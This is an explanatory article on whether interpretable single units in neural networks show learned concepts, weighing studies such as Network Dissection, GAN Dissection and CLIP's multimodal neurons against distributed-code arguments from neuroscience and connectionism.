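# Do interpretable units show that neural networks understand concepts? The debate over single units and distributed representations

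## Units, codes and the three claims in dispute

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the details of that arithmetic. It adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the millions or billions, until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Researchers then have to look inside the network to find out what it has learned. They find that some components respond to things people have words for, such as beds, trees, hats or a positive tone in a review.

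Some researchers take components with a readable meaning as evidence that the network has learned concepts. Others reply that these components don't necessarily matter more to the network's performance than the rest, and that patterns across many components carry the concepts. Neuroscientists had a similar argument about brain cells decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Units and directions

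A network works in layers, each of which takes in the numbers that the layer before it produced. A *unit* is one component of a layer, and its *activation* is the number it puts out for a particular input. Typically a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative sums into zero. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but three are enough to show how the pieces fit. Suppose a layer gives these made-up activations for four photographs:

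| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 2 minus unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Forest | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tree-lined street | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Car park | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 1 is active only for the bedroom, which suggests calling it a bed unit. Units 2 and 3 are harder to read. No cut-off on either unit separates the two photographs with trees, the forest and the street, from the other two, because unit 2 gives the forest and the car park the same value, 4, and unit 3 gives the bedroom and the street the same value, 2. Subtracting unit 3 from unit 2 gives 3 for both tree photographs and 0 for the others, so the information about trees is in the layer but not in any single unit.

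If we treat the three activations as coordinates, each photograph is a point in a three-dimensional *activation space*, with the bedroom at (5, 2, 2). A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of the units. The direction that separates trees has weights (0, 1, −1), so a photograph's reading along it is unit 2's activation minus unit 3's. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight; unit 1 is (1, 0, 0). A layer's activation space has one axis per unit but infinitely many directions, and a network may even store more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

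In a convolutional network that processes images, a layer applies each of its calculations at every location in the picture. Each calculation therefore yields a grid of numbers, called a *channel* or feature map. Researchers usually count the channel as one unit, which still gives a single number at any one location. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, describes one such unit in VGG-16, an image classifier trained to distinguish kinds of places. Unit 208, in a late layer, is strongly active where the picture shows a person wearing a hat, across many poses, settings and types of hat, and only weakly active for people without one.

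### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A layer's *code* is the way it represents concepts. In a local code, one unit stands for each concept, as unit 1 seems to for beds. In a distributed code, a pattern across many units represents each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Both definitions go back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a founding text of the parallel distributed processing research programme. A sparse code lies between local and distributed codes, with a few units out of many representing each concept. The differences between these codes are a matter of degree. A concept represented by two units would use most of a layer of three, but would have a very sparse code in a layer of five hundred.

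A code is also local or distributed only relative to some list of things. Plaut and McClelland (2010) illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* with an early model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The word layer is local for words, while the letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates four letter units that are each also used in other words.

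Local codes are much easier to follow than distributed ones, but Hinton and colleagues gave several reasons for a network to use a distributed code. The easiest to see is generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, the new fact changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit, so extending the fact to gorillas takes an extra process. If chimpanzees and gorillas are instead represented by similar patterns over the same units, changing the effects of one pattern also changes the effects of the other, and the network generalises the fact to gorillas. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, further adjustments tie the fact to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

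Another reason is economy. To record where a dot lies on a plane, a local code gives each unit its own small zone, so accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. If each unit instead has a large circular zone that overlaps many others, each unit is less precise, but the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, which happens more often when zones are large. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, Hinton and colleagues showed that accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. The scheme breaks down when many dots crowd together, because each zone then contains several of them. Where it works, a researcher who inspected one unit at a time would find only imprecise detectors and might well miss how precise the whole pattern is.

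### Grandmother cells and their critics

The opposing tradition starts from recordings of single brain cells. By the early 1970s, neuroscientists had found cells in the visual system that responded to edges at a particular angle, and others that responded to shapes as complex as a hand. In 1972, Horace Barlow generalised from such findings to what he called a neuron doctrine, which held that every element of perception corresponds to the activity of a few neurons.

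Jerome Lettvin had already caricatured the idea in a 1969 lecture at MIT. As Barwich (2019) recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science*, Lettvin told students about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treats Portnoy, the mother-ridden hero of Philip Roth's novel, by finding and removing the brain cells that encode his mother. In the version that Zimmer (2009) retold for *Discover* magazine, the patient afterwards remembers his Thursday blintzes as wonderful but stares blankly when the surgeon asks who cooked them. The surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. The name stuck, but Barwich points out that scientists used it both for a cell that responds to one particular grandmother and for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general.

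*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Of 993 recorded signals, 343 came from single neurons and the rest from small groups of them. In total, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those stayed selective across different views of the same person or thing. Out of 87 images, one neuron fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and the letters of her name, which share no visual feature that could explain the response.

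Even so, the researchers declined to claim one neuron per person, because some of the cells had responded to two different people. They could also test only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise in a session of about half an hour, so a cell that responded to one of the pictures probably responds to many other things as well. The Aniston neuron, for example, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Plaut and McClelland cite a later estimate by Quian Quiroga and others that a familiar picture activates about two in every thousand neurons in this part of the brain. With roughly a billion neurons there, each picture would activate about two million, and each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 different objects. These numbers describe a sparse code, far from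 both the dedicated cells in Lettvin's story of the surgeon and a code in which every cell responds a little to everything.

Most neuroscientists hold that the brain recognises objects through patterns over many cells. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued against them in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), and Plaut and McClelland wrote one of the replies. Their main objection was that nobody can say which "one thing" a cell represents. A person can recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, so the cell would have to stand for toast in general. But there are many kinds of toast, they argued, and however finely the hypothesis divides categories among cells, some further distinction will matter in some situation and the code will miss it. Bowers answered that the hypothesis covers only familiar categories, a point he repeats in *The persistent and unreasonable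 confusion regarding grandmother cells*. McClelland needs a cell for one particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and cells at lower levels of the visual system can represent the rest of the detail.

That answer meets the complaint that the brain would run out of cells. It is a weaker answer to the point about the toast, because it concedes that much of what a person perceives about a tulip lies outside the tulip cell. Bowers had also distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it "codes for", and this distinction matters more for artificial networks than whether grandmother cells exist. Plaut and McClelland took "codes for" to refer to the knowledge stored in a unit's connections, and they found a clear case in the reading model. If the single word unit for "time" is removed, the model no longer treats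 those four letters as a word, even though all four letter units still respond to them.

### Match, use and understanding

That kind of removal is routine in an artificial network but hard to do one cell at a time in a living brain. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) lists what a researcher can observe in an artificial network: the activation of every unit on any input, every weight, and the effect of any intervention. *Ablation* means fixing a unit's activation, usually at zero, and running the network again. The change in output measures what the network can no longer do without that unit.

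Arguments about interpretable units tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a unit matches a concept, that the network uses the unit, and that the network understands the concept.

A match is a correlation between a unit's activations and the labels people have given to the same pictures. Network Dissection, the method in Bau's thesis, makes this comparison on a large scale. Even a perfect match doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the unit. If the next layer of the toy network gives unit 1 a weight of zero, ablating unit 1 changes nothing, even though it matches beds perfectly. Unit 3 matches nothing anyone would name, but ablating it raises the reading along the tree direction from 0 to 2 for the bedroom and from 0 to 4 for the car park. A later layer that classifies a photograph as containing a tree whenever the reading is above 1 would then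 do so for all four photographs.

Ablation is therefore the natural test of whether a network uses a unit, although a null result does not rule out use. When two units carry the same signal, removing either one alone may do little. Bau reports that removing the hat unit from VGG-16 made the network worse at recognising baseball fields and construction sites. This shows only that the network relied on whatever the unit measures, though the obvious explanation, that it could no longer see the caps and helmets, may be right. Bau calls such evidence circumstantial because nobody can ask a classifier what it perceives.

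The claim that a network understands a concept is about the whole network, and the evidence it needs depends on what "understands" means. Bau, writing about networks that generate pictures of scenes, asks whether such a network "knows" about a tree in a deliberately limited sense. The network would have to treat trees as a class of object separate from buildings and roads, with their own appearance and typical locations. It would not need the full idea of a tree, and it has never seen branches move in the wind. Someone who means more than this by understanding will want more evidence than a matching unit and a successful ablation.

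The lack of a unit that matches a concept also doesn't show that a network fails to understand it. A network with a distributed code may handle trees very well even if none of its units resembles a tree detector. Knowing every part of such a network may not be enough to explain it. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that people who set all of a network's connections by hand can easily think they understand its behaviour, but that this understanding can often be illusory if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

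## The case that concept-matching units show learned meaning

Bau deliberately studies single units, though this might be a poor way to understand a network if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern, as Hinton and colleagues warned. In the thesis that describes the hat unit, Bau asks whether deep neural networks contain concepts, and starts from the "simplistic proposal" that a single neuron might represent one concept. Bau accepts that most neuroscientists favour distributed codes, but the proposal gives researchers specific questions to answer: which neurons match which concepts, and what the network uses those neurons for.

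Bau and others have built a three-step argument on this proposal. Some units match concepts that people have words for, networks form these units without being taught the concepts, and switching a unit off or on changes the network's output as expected for that concept. A match alone is only a correlation, but if networks keep forming such units without being taught to, the concepts probably help with the task. If switching off tree units removes trees from a picture, the network was using those units to make trees.

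### Objects inside a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, offices and streets. The labels named the place but none of the objects in it. The researchers chose places because their parts are mostly objects, such as the bed, lamp and side table in a bedroom, so people would have a good chance of recognising the parts if the network broke scenes into them. With faces, nobody knows which parts a network ought to pick out, because parts without names may be more useful for recognition than the mouth, eyes and nose.

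An experiment on whole photographs suggested that the network did rely on objects. Zhou and colleagues took pictures that the network classified correctly and deleted one labelled region at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the network got the place wrong. The remaining regions were roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the place. In bedrooms they included the bed in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. In bookstores they included a bookcase in 96% of cases.

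To find the part of a picture that a single unit responded to, the researchers covered a small patch, ran the picture through the network again and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this at about 5,000 positions in each picture. In the network's last convolutional stage, a unit's connections cover a square 195 pixels wide, but the area that affected its activation was about 72 pixels wide on average. The researchers cut out these areas from the 60 images that activated each unit most. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme by type, from simple colours up to objects and whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

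Of the 256 units in the last stage, fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a particular kind of lamp. Zhou and colleagues compared this scene network with one of the same design trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show. The scene network had more object units, even though it had never received object labels. Still, 115 of its 256 units did not detect objects, and the researchers could not rule out that textures or parts of objects accounted for some of the responses.

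### Scoring a match

Asking people about every unit is impractical in networks with many thousands of them. It also reveals little about how a unit behaves beyond the images that activate it most. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced these human judgements with a calculation. It treated each unit as a detector that marks where a concept appears in a picture, and scored those marks against human labels.

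The labels come from Broden, a collection that the team assembled from five existing image datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though textures and scenes apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the procedure runs as follows:

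1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position of its grid.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. Each unit gets its own threshold, since an activation that is high for one unit may be ordinary for another.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring values. This upsampling is necessary because late layers have coarse grids, such as 13 by 13.
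4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled with each concept, adding up the counts over the images.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU). If *M*(*x*) is the unit's mask on image *x* and *L*(*x*) is the set of pixels with the concept's label, then

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

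The numerator counts the pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. The score is 1 if the sets coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The sums include only images that have some label of the same type as the concept, so images without texture labels do not lower a texture unit's score. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the unit gets the label with the highest score.

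A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. Suppose a unit's mask and a concept's labels each cover 1,000 pixels and have 77 in common. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 77 = 1,923 pixels, and 77 / 1,923 is just over 0.04. The unit counts as a detector even though 92% of its mask lies outside the concept and it misses 92% of the concept. The best units score much higher. One unit in ResNet-152, a deeper network, matched trains with an IoU of 0.293, which would mean an overlap of about 45% if the masks were equal in size.

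Low scores are partly due to the method. A mask covers only about 0.5% of positions, so if sky filled a tenth of the picture area, a unit whose mask fell entirely on sky could score no more than 0.05. A low IoU therefore doesn't distinguish a unit that is usually wrong from one that is right but marks only a small part of the concept's area. According to Bau and colleagues, moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This is good support for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify the label on any particular unit that scores 0.05.

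For that, the team went back to human judgement. Raters looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained on places. They first checked descriptions that other people had written, and a unit counted as interpretable if its description held up. They then judged whether the automatic label also described most of the patches, without knowing which phrases came from people and which from the program. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same project, break the results down by layer, from the first (conv1) to the last (conv5):

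| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

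Colours account for 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer but only 6% in the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. We would expect this pattern from a network that builds complicated things out of simple ones. The automatic labels also improve with depth, but at conv5 raters accepted only 71% of them, compared with 91% of the human-written descriptions. Only 194 of that layer's 256 units were interpretable, so roughly 138, a little over half of the layer, had an automatic label that people found descriptive.

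Bau and colleagues also found that randomly rotating the layer leaves far fewer matching units, even though the rotation removes no information. They took this as a sign that the matches are not due to chance. Even so, on the project's web page they call the observations "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a scene network forms units for the objects that appear most often in its photographs or for those that best tell one kind of place from another. Using 8,220 fully labelled photographs of the same 205 kinds of place, they counted how common each object was and for how many kinds of place it was the most informative object. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common it was and 0.84 with how often it was the most informative. This supports the idea that the network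 forms units for the objects that help with its task.

The best-documented single case comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied the version of VGG-16 that has the hat unit. In their updated procedure, each mask covers the top 1% of activations, and the object labels come from a separate network trained to outline objects. Five of the 365 places that VGG-16 learned to recognise involve aviation: airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways. Photographs of these places don't always contain an aircraft, and none of the place labels names one. Yet unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matches airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09.

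That score is modest, so the researchers tried the unit on ImageNet, which shares no images or categories with the training set. They classified a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Quirks of the original photographs can't easily explain this result, but the background may still have helped, because pictures of airliners also tend to contain sky and runways.

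How far the network was "untaught" is debatable, because although nobody labelled the airplanes, people did label the airfields, which is a strong hint. Bau, Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at networks that had learned without human labels, from tasks such as colouring in black-and-white photographs, solving picture puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture units but relatively few object units. The colouring network had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour. Learning from unlabelled pictures was not enough by itself to produce a rich set of object detectors, and the concepts that emerged depended on what the task required.

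Changes in individual units during training and retraining also support this case, with a complication. Zhou and colleagues followed units through training and found one that responded to roads before it responded to cars. When they retrained an object classifier to recognise places, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units became units for horses and cows. Of the 117 units in that layer whose concept changed, 96 switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 to a similar type of object. Retraining gave units concepts that suited the new task, but the new concepts mostly resembled the old ones in appearance.

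Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, make a cleaner test because their training uses no labels. A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined generators each trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they can't be detecting objects in it. The researchers instead compared each unit's activations with the objects in the finished picture, which a segmentation network outlined.

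Matching units appeared here too, mostly in the middle layers. Almost no unit in the first layer matched an object, and units in the last layers matched materials, edges and colours. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and the researchers could see nothing obvious that the tables shared apart from being tables.

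### Switching units off and on

To find out whether matching units help to draw the objects they match, Bau, Zhu and colleagues intervened in the generator in two ways. They ablated a set of units, or inserted them by fixing their activations at a high value, and measured how much of the concept appeared in the picture each time. The difference is the average causal effect of the set of units *U* on the concept *c*:

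δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*(picture with *U* inserted)] − E[*s*(picture with *U* ablated)]

Here *s* is 1 where the segmentation network finds the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many pictures and locations. The first term should be much larger than the second if the units cause trees to appear, and about equal to it if they are only correlated with trees.

Bau and colleagues studied a layer of 512 units in the church generator. When they ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, the tree area fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had stood in front of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows. The researchers concluded that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows, and has learned a structured model rather than a flat arrangement of visible pixels.

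Inserting units gave an even more suggestive result. The team took 20 units that matched doors and switched them on in the same way at one location at a time. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited that building. It worked especially well where there was already a window, but produced almost no doors in the sky or on a tree. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) follows the change through the later layers, where its effect is larger at building locations than near trees and sky. So later layers combine the door units' signal with information about the surroundings, rather than drawing a fixed door wherever the units are switched on. The researchers could not explain how these layers suppress a door in the sky.

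Supporters of the three-step argument see this as the point where matching units begin to look like concepts. In this generator, a door can take many forms and belongs in certain places. The generator would have learned that doors go on buildings from many of its training pictures, without anyone writing down the rule.

Some objects were harder to remove than others. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of the corresponding area, but tables and chairs shrank or thinned out and rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. That would fit the idea of learned knowledge about scenes, but they did not test it. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units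 help to draw the chairs.

The same method can repair a generator. The researchers spent about ten minutes looking through the images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units that seemed to cause ugly distortions. Ablating these units lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time.

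These experiments show that small, readable sets of units have specific effects, but not that one unit carries one concept. The team worked with sets because they found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. Even 20 tree units accounted for only about half of the tree area. In a kitchen generator, the activity of a unit that matched windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive. Neuroscientists would call this use of a few units per object a sparse code. Researchers can run a similar test on classifiers by removing units and measuring the loss of accuracy, but those results are more disputed.

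### Faces, names and written words

The units described so far could all be responding to appearance, since doors look more or less alike, and so do airplanes. This is harder to argue for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the part of CLIP that processes images and found a unit that responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the written word "spider". Like the Halle Berry neuron, it responded to things that share a meaning but hardly any visual features. By contrast, a unit for people in an older image classifier responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings or text.

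Besides the Spider-Man unit, Goh and colleagues found units for emotions, regions of the world, religions, seasons and art styles. They checked 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Some polysemantic units responded to things that were superficially linked. One, for example, responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

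To see how specific a unit could be, Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 images by hand for a unit that responded to Donald Trump. Among the images that activated it most strongly, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to him. The unit also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The researchers describe such a unit as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. They compare the units to topics and avoid the term "concept neurons" because they think it would encourage people to read too much into them.

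CLIP's units also carry a good deal of usable information. Goh and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories that used an average of only three units per category. The correct category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. Because the units respond to both pictures and text, adding text to a picture could make CLIP misclassify it. When the researchers added the word "iPod" to a picture of a meerkat, the model classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. In another case, dollar signs on a picture of a dog activated a unit for finance, and the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. These errors are weaker evidence that the units affect the model's output than the GAN experiments are, because writing on a picture can change many activations at once.

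The claim that nobody taught the concepts is weaker here too. CLIP's training captions were full of names and topics, so we would expect the model to learn to connect Spider-Man's picture with his name. It is more surprising that the image side of the model learned to read words in images, and that single units responded to both the written word and the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* reports that such units can form without training on pictures and text together. The researchers connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to a separate image network through a single linear layer. One unit in GPT-J was most active for images of water, and it made the model more likely to produce words such as "swimming" and "fishes".

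Many things that CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. It represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units, often related ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, gives the example of San Francisco. CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in the city, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no unit for San Francisco and no obvious way to represent it by combining units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was encoded in a direction or some more complicated structure.

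### Diagnoses in tables

Researchers are still looking for concept neurons in new kinds of network. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) studied TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and four tasks, such as predicting who would need intensive care within 12 hours. They treated hospital diagnosis codes as the concepts and tested whether any of the model's 2,304 neurons stood out for a single code.

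They used two measures. A neuron's *surprisal* for a diagnosis is −log *p*, where *p* is the fraction of all neurons that share at least as much information with that diagnosis, so it is high when few neurons are as informative. *Selectivity* is the surprisal for one diagnosis divided by the sum of the neuron's surprisals for all the diagnoses, so a neuron that stood out for only one diagnosis would score 1. Most neurons did not stand out for any diagnosis. In two of the four tasks, the best candidates were statistically significant: a neuron for congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73, and one for transport accidents, with 0.62.

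Knauer and Rodner conclude that interpretable neurons can arise naturally and that a simple search can sometimes find them. They found no grandmother cells, because no neuron came close enough to a selectivity of 1. The labels also deserve some caution, because when congenital malformations were present, the inputs most closely tied to the first neuron's activity were earlier stays in intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, none of which is specific to congenital malformations.

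In the follow-up *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) searched for concept-matching neurons in a newer version of TabPFN, using a more careful statistical test. They repeatedly shuffled the diagnoses among the patients to see how strong a match could arise by chance. One neuron responded more to a particular group of fluid and salt disorders than to dehydration, although the model's input combines such conditions in a single column. Another responded to circulatory disease in general, and its activity was closely tied to separate columns for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. The input does not appear to have given the model either category directly. But fewer than 1% of the neurons passed the test, and neither study switched any of them off to see whether the predictions would change.

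## The case that concepts are carried by many units together

CLIP could often recognise San Francisco even though researchers found no unit for the city. Supporters of distributed codes expect most concepts to be like this, with patterns across many units representing them. They see a unit that matches a concept as an easy case that attracts attention. They argue that, in theory, a distributed code can represent more things, generalise better and survive damage. They also cite measurements of brains and trained networks.

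### How much a layer can represent

Ten units that can each be on or off can represent 10 things if each unit stands for one thing. If each pattern of exactly three active units stands for one thing, they can represent (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120. If every pattern stands for one thing, including the pattern with all units off, they can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) give the general rule that *N* on/off units can represent *N* things in a local code and 2^*N* in a dense code, where about half the units are active at any time.

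Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, make a similar counting argument against one unit per concept. To interpret a complicated scene, a network may need far more concepts than a layer has units. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while the Broden collection alone has labels for 1,197 concepts. If the network distinguishes more concepts than it has units, it must represent some of them with combinations of units, though it could still have dedicated units for the few dozen concepts that matter most to its task.

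Extra capacity can make a code ambiguous when several objects appear at once. Suppose that in the three-unit code one object activates units 1, 2 and 3, and another activates units 4, 5 and 6. When both appear, the six active units include 20 possible patterns of three. A later layer cannot distinguish the two patterns that represent real objects from the other 18, which Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls "ghost" items. A local code avoids this problem, while a dense code can represent only one item at a time.

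### Generalisation and damage

High capacity alone doesn't help a network learn. If patterns are assigned at random, similar things need not have similar patterns, and Foldiak and Endres point out that such a code would not generalise sensibly. The benefit that Hinton and colleagues described in their example of chimpanzees and gorillas depends on overlap between patterns. Suppose chimpanzees activate units 1, 2, 3 and 4, gorillas activate units 1, 2, 3 and 5, and tulips activate units 6 to 9. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network adds 0.25 to the connection from each chimpanzee unit to an output for liking onions. The chimpanzee pattern now adds 1 to that output, the gorilla pattern adds 0.75 and the tulip pattern adds nothing.

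The same overlap is harmful when the facts are unrelated, because learning one then disturbs the other. Hinton and colleagues call this interference. They still thought that distributed codes had an advantage in learning new concepts, since a local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. With a distributed code, the network can instead make small changes to many existing connections until a new pattern becomes stable.

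To study damage, they trained a small network to link 20 written words to randomly chosen meanings. Each of the 20 units in its middle layer helped represent many words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and removing a unit typically raised the error rate a little for several words. If each word had had its own unit, removing one would have made the network fail completely on one word, or on 5% of tests if all the words came up equally often. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers compared these errors to those of people with a certain kind of brain damage, who may read "peach" as "apricot".

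A local code can also survive damage if it has spare copies. Földiák gives the example of units that each work 99% of the time. If two of them represent the same thing and fail independently, at least one works 99.99% of the time. Barrett and colleagues summarise ablation experiments by Morcos and others in which image classifiers mostly kept working after losing a unit. A network that does this may have a distributed code or just duplicate units.

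Relearning after damage is a better test. Hinton and colleagues added noise to the connections of the middle units until accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, then retrained the network with a few words left out. The network also improved substantially on the omitted words, even though meanings were assigned at random and the retrained words therefore gave no information about them. All the connections help to encode the retrained words, so correcting the connections for those words also removes noise that affects the omitted ones. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover the omitted words this way.

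These arguments show that a distributed code is possible and often useful, and the simulation shows that one small network learned one, but neither shows that a modern image classifier or language model has one. A network might lack these advantages or get them in some other way, so researchers have to measure which kind of code it uses.

### Neurons that look untuned

Neuroscientists have found that cells with clear preferences, such as those that respond to edges at a particular angle, are relatively uncommon. Barrett and colleagues review several studies in which cells with ambiguous preferences carried a good deal of information about an animal's task, especially when researchers analysed them as a population. In one of these studies, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) examined *mixed selectivity*, the tendency of a neuron to respond to a combination of things rather than to just one.

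A population of cells can carry information that its individual members seem to lack if their weak signals add up. Suppose a cell's average activity differs between two pictures by only a fifth of the standard deviation of its random variation. A guess based on that cell alone would be right about 54% of the time, so an experimenter might well call the cell untuned. Adding up the activity of 100 such cells would raise the figure to about 84%, and 400 cells would raise it to about 98%, if their random variations were independent and normally distributed.

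Mixed cells also make new computations possible. Suppose an animal sees two pictures in a row, each either A or B, and should respond only if they match. One cell has activity 1 if the first picture is A and 0 if it is B, and a second cell does the same for the second picture. A later cell that responds when a weighted sum of these two activities is above a threshold can't solve the task. Its sums for the two matches, (1, 1) and (0, 0), have the same total as its sums for the two mismatches, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it can't respond to both matches and neither mismatch. Adding a third cell that has activity 1 only when both pictures are A solves the problem, because twice its activity minus the activities of the other two is 0 for both matches and −1 for both mismatches. Rigotti and colleagues argued that cells like the third one greatly increase the number and complexity of tasks an animal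 can learn.

*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, from 2024, reports that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, has some cells selective only for a number or only for a decision, and others with mixed selectivity. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, from 2026, reports that selectivity was random and mixed at first, but became simpler and more structured as animals learned a complex task over several days. The structured code then helped the animals apply the learned rule to new stimuli. Mixed selectivity therefore occurs in brains, but in this study generalisation improved as it declined.

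### Combining the units of an image classifier

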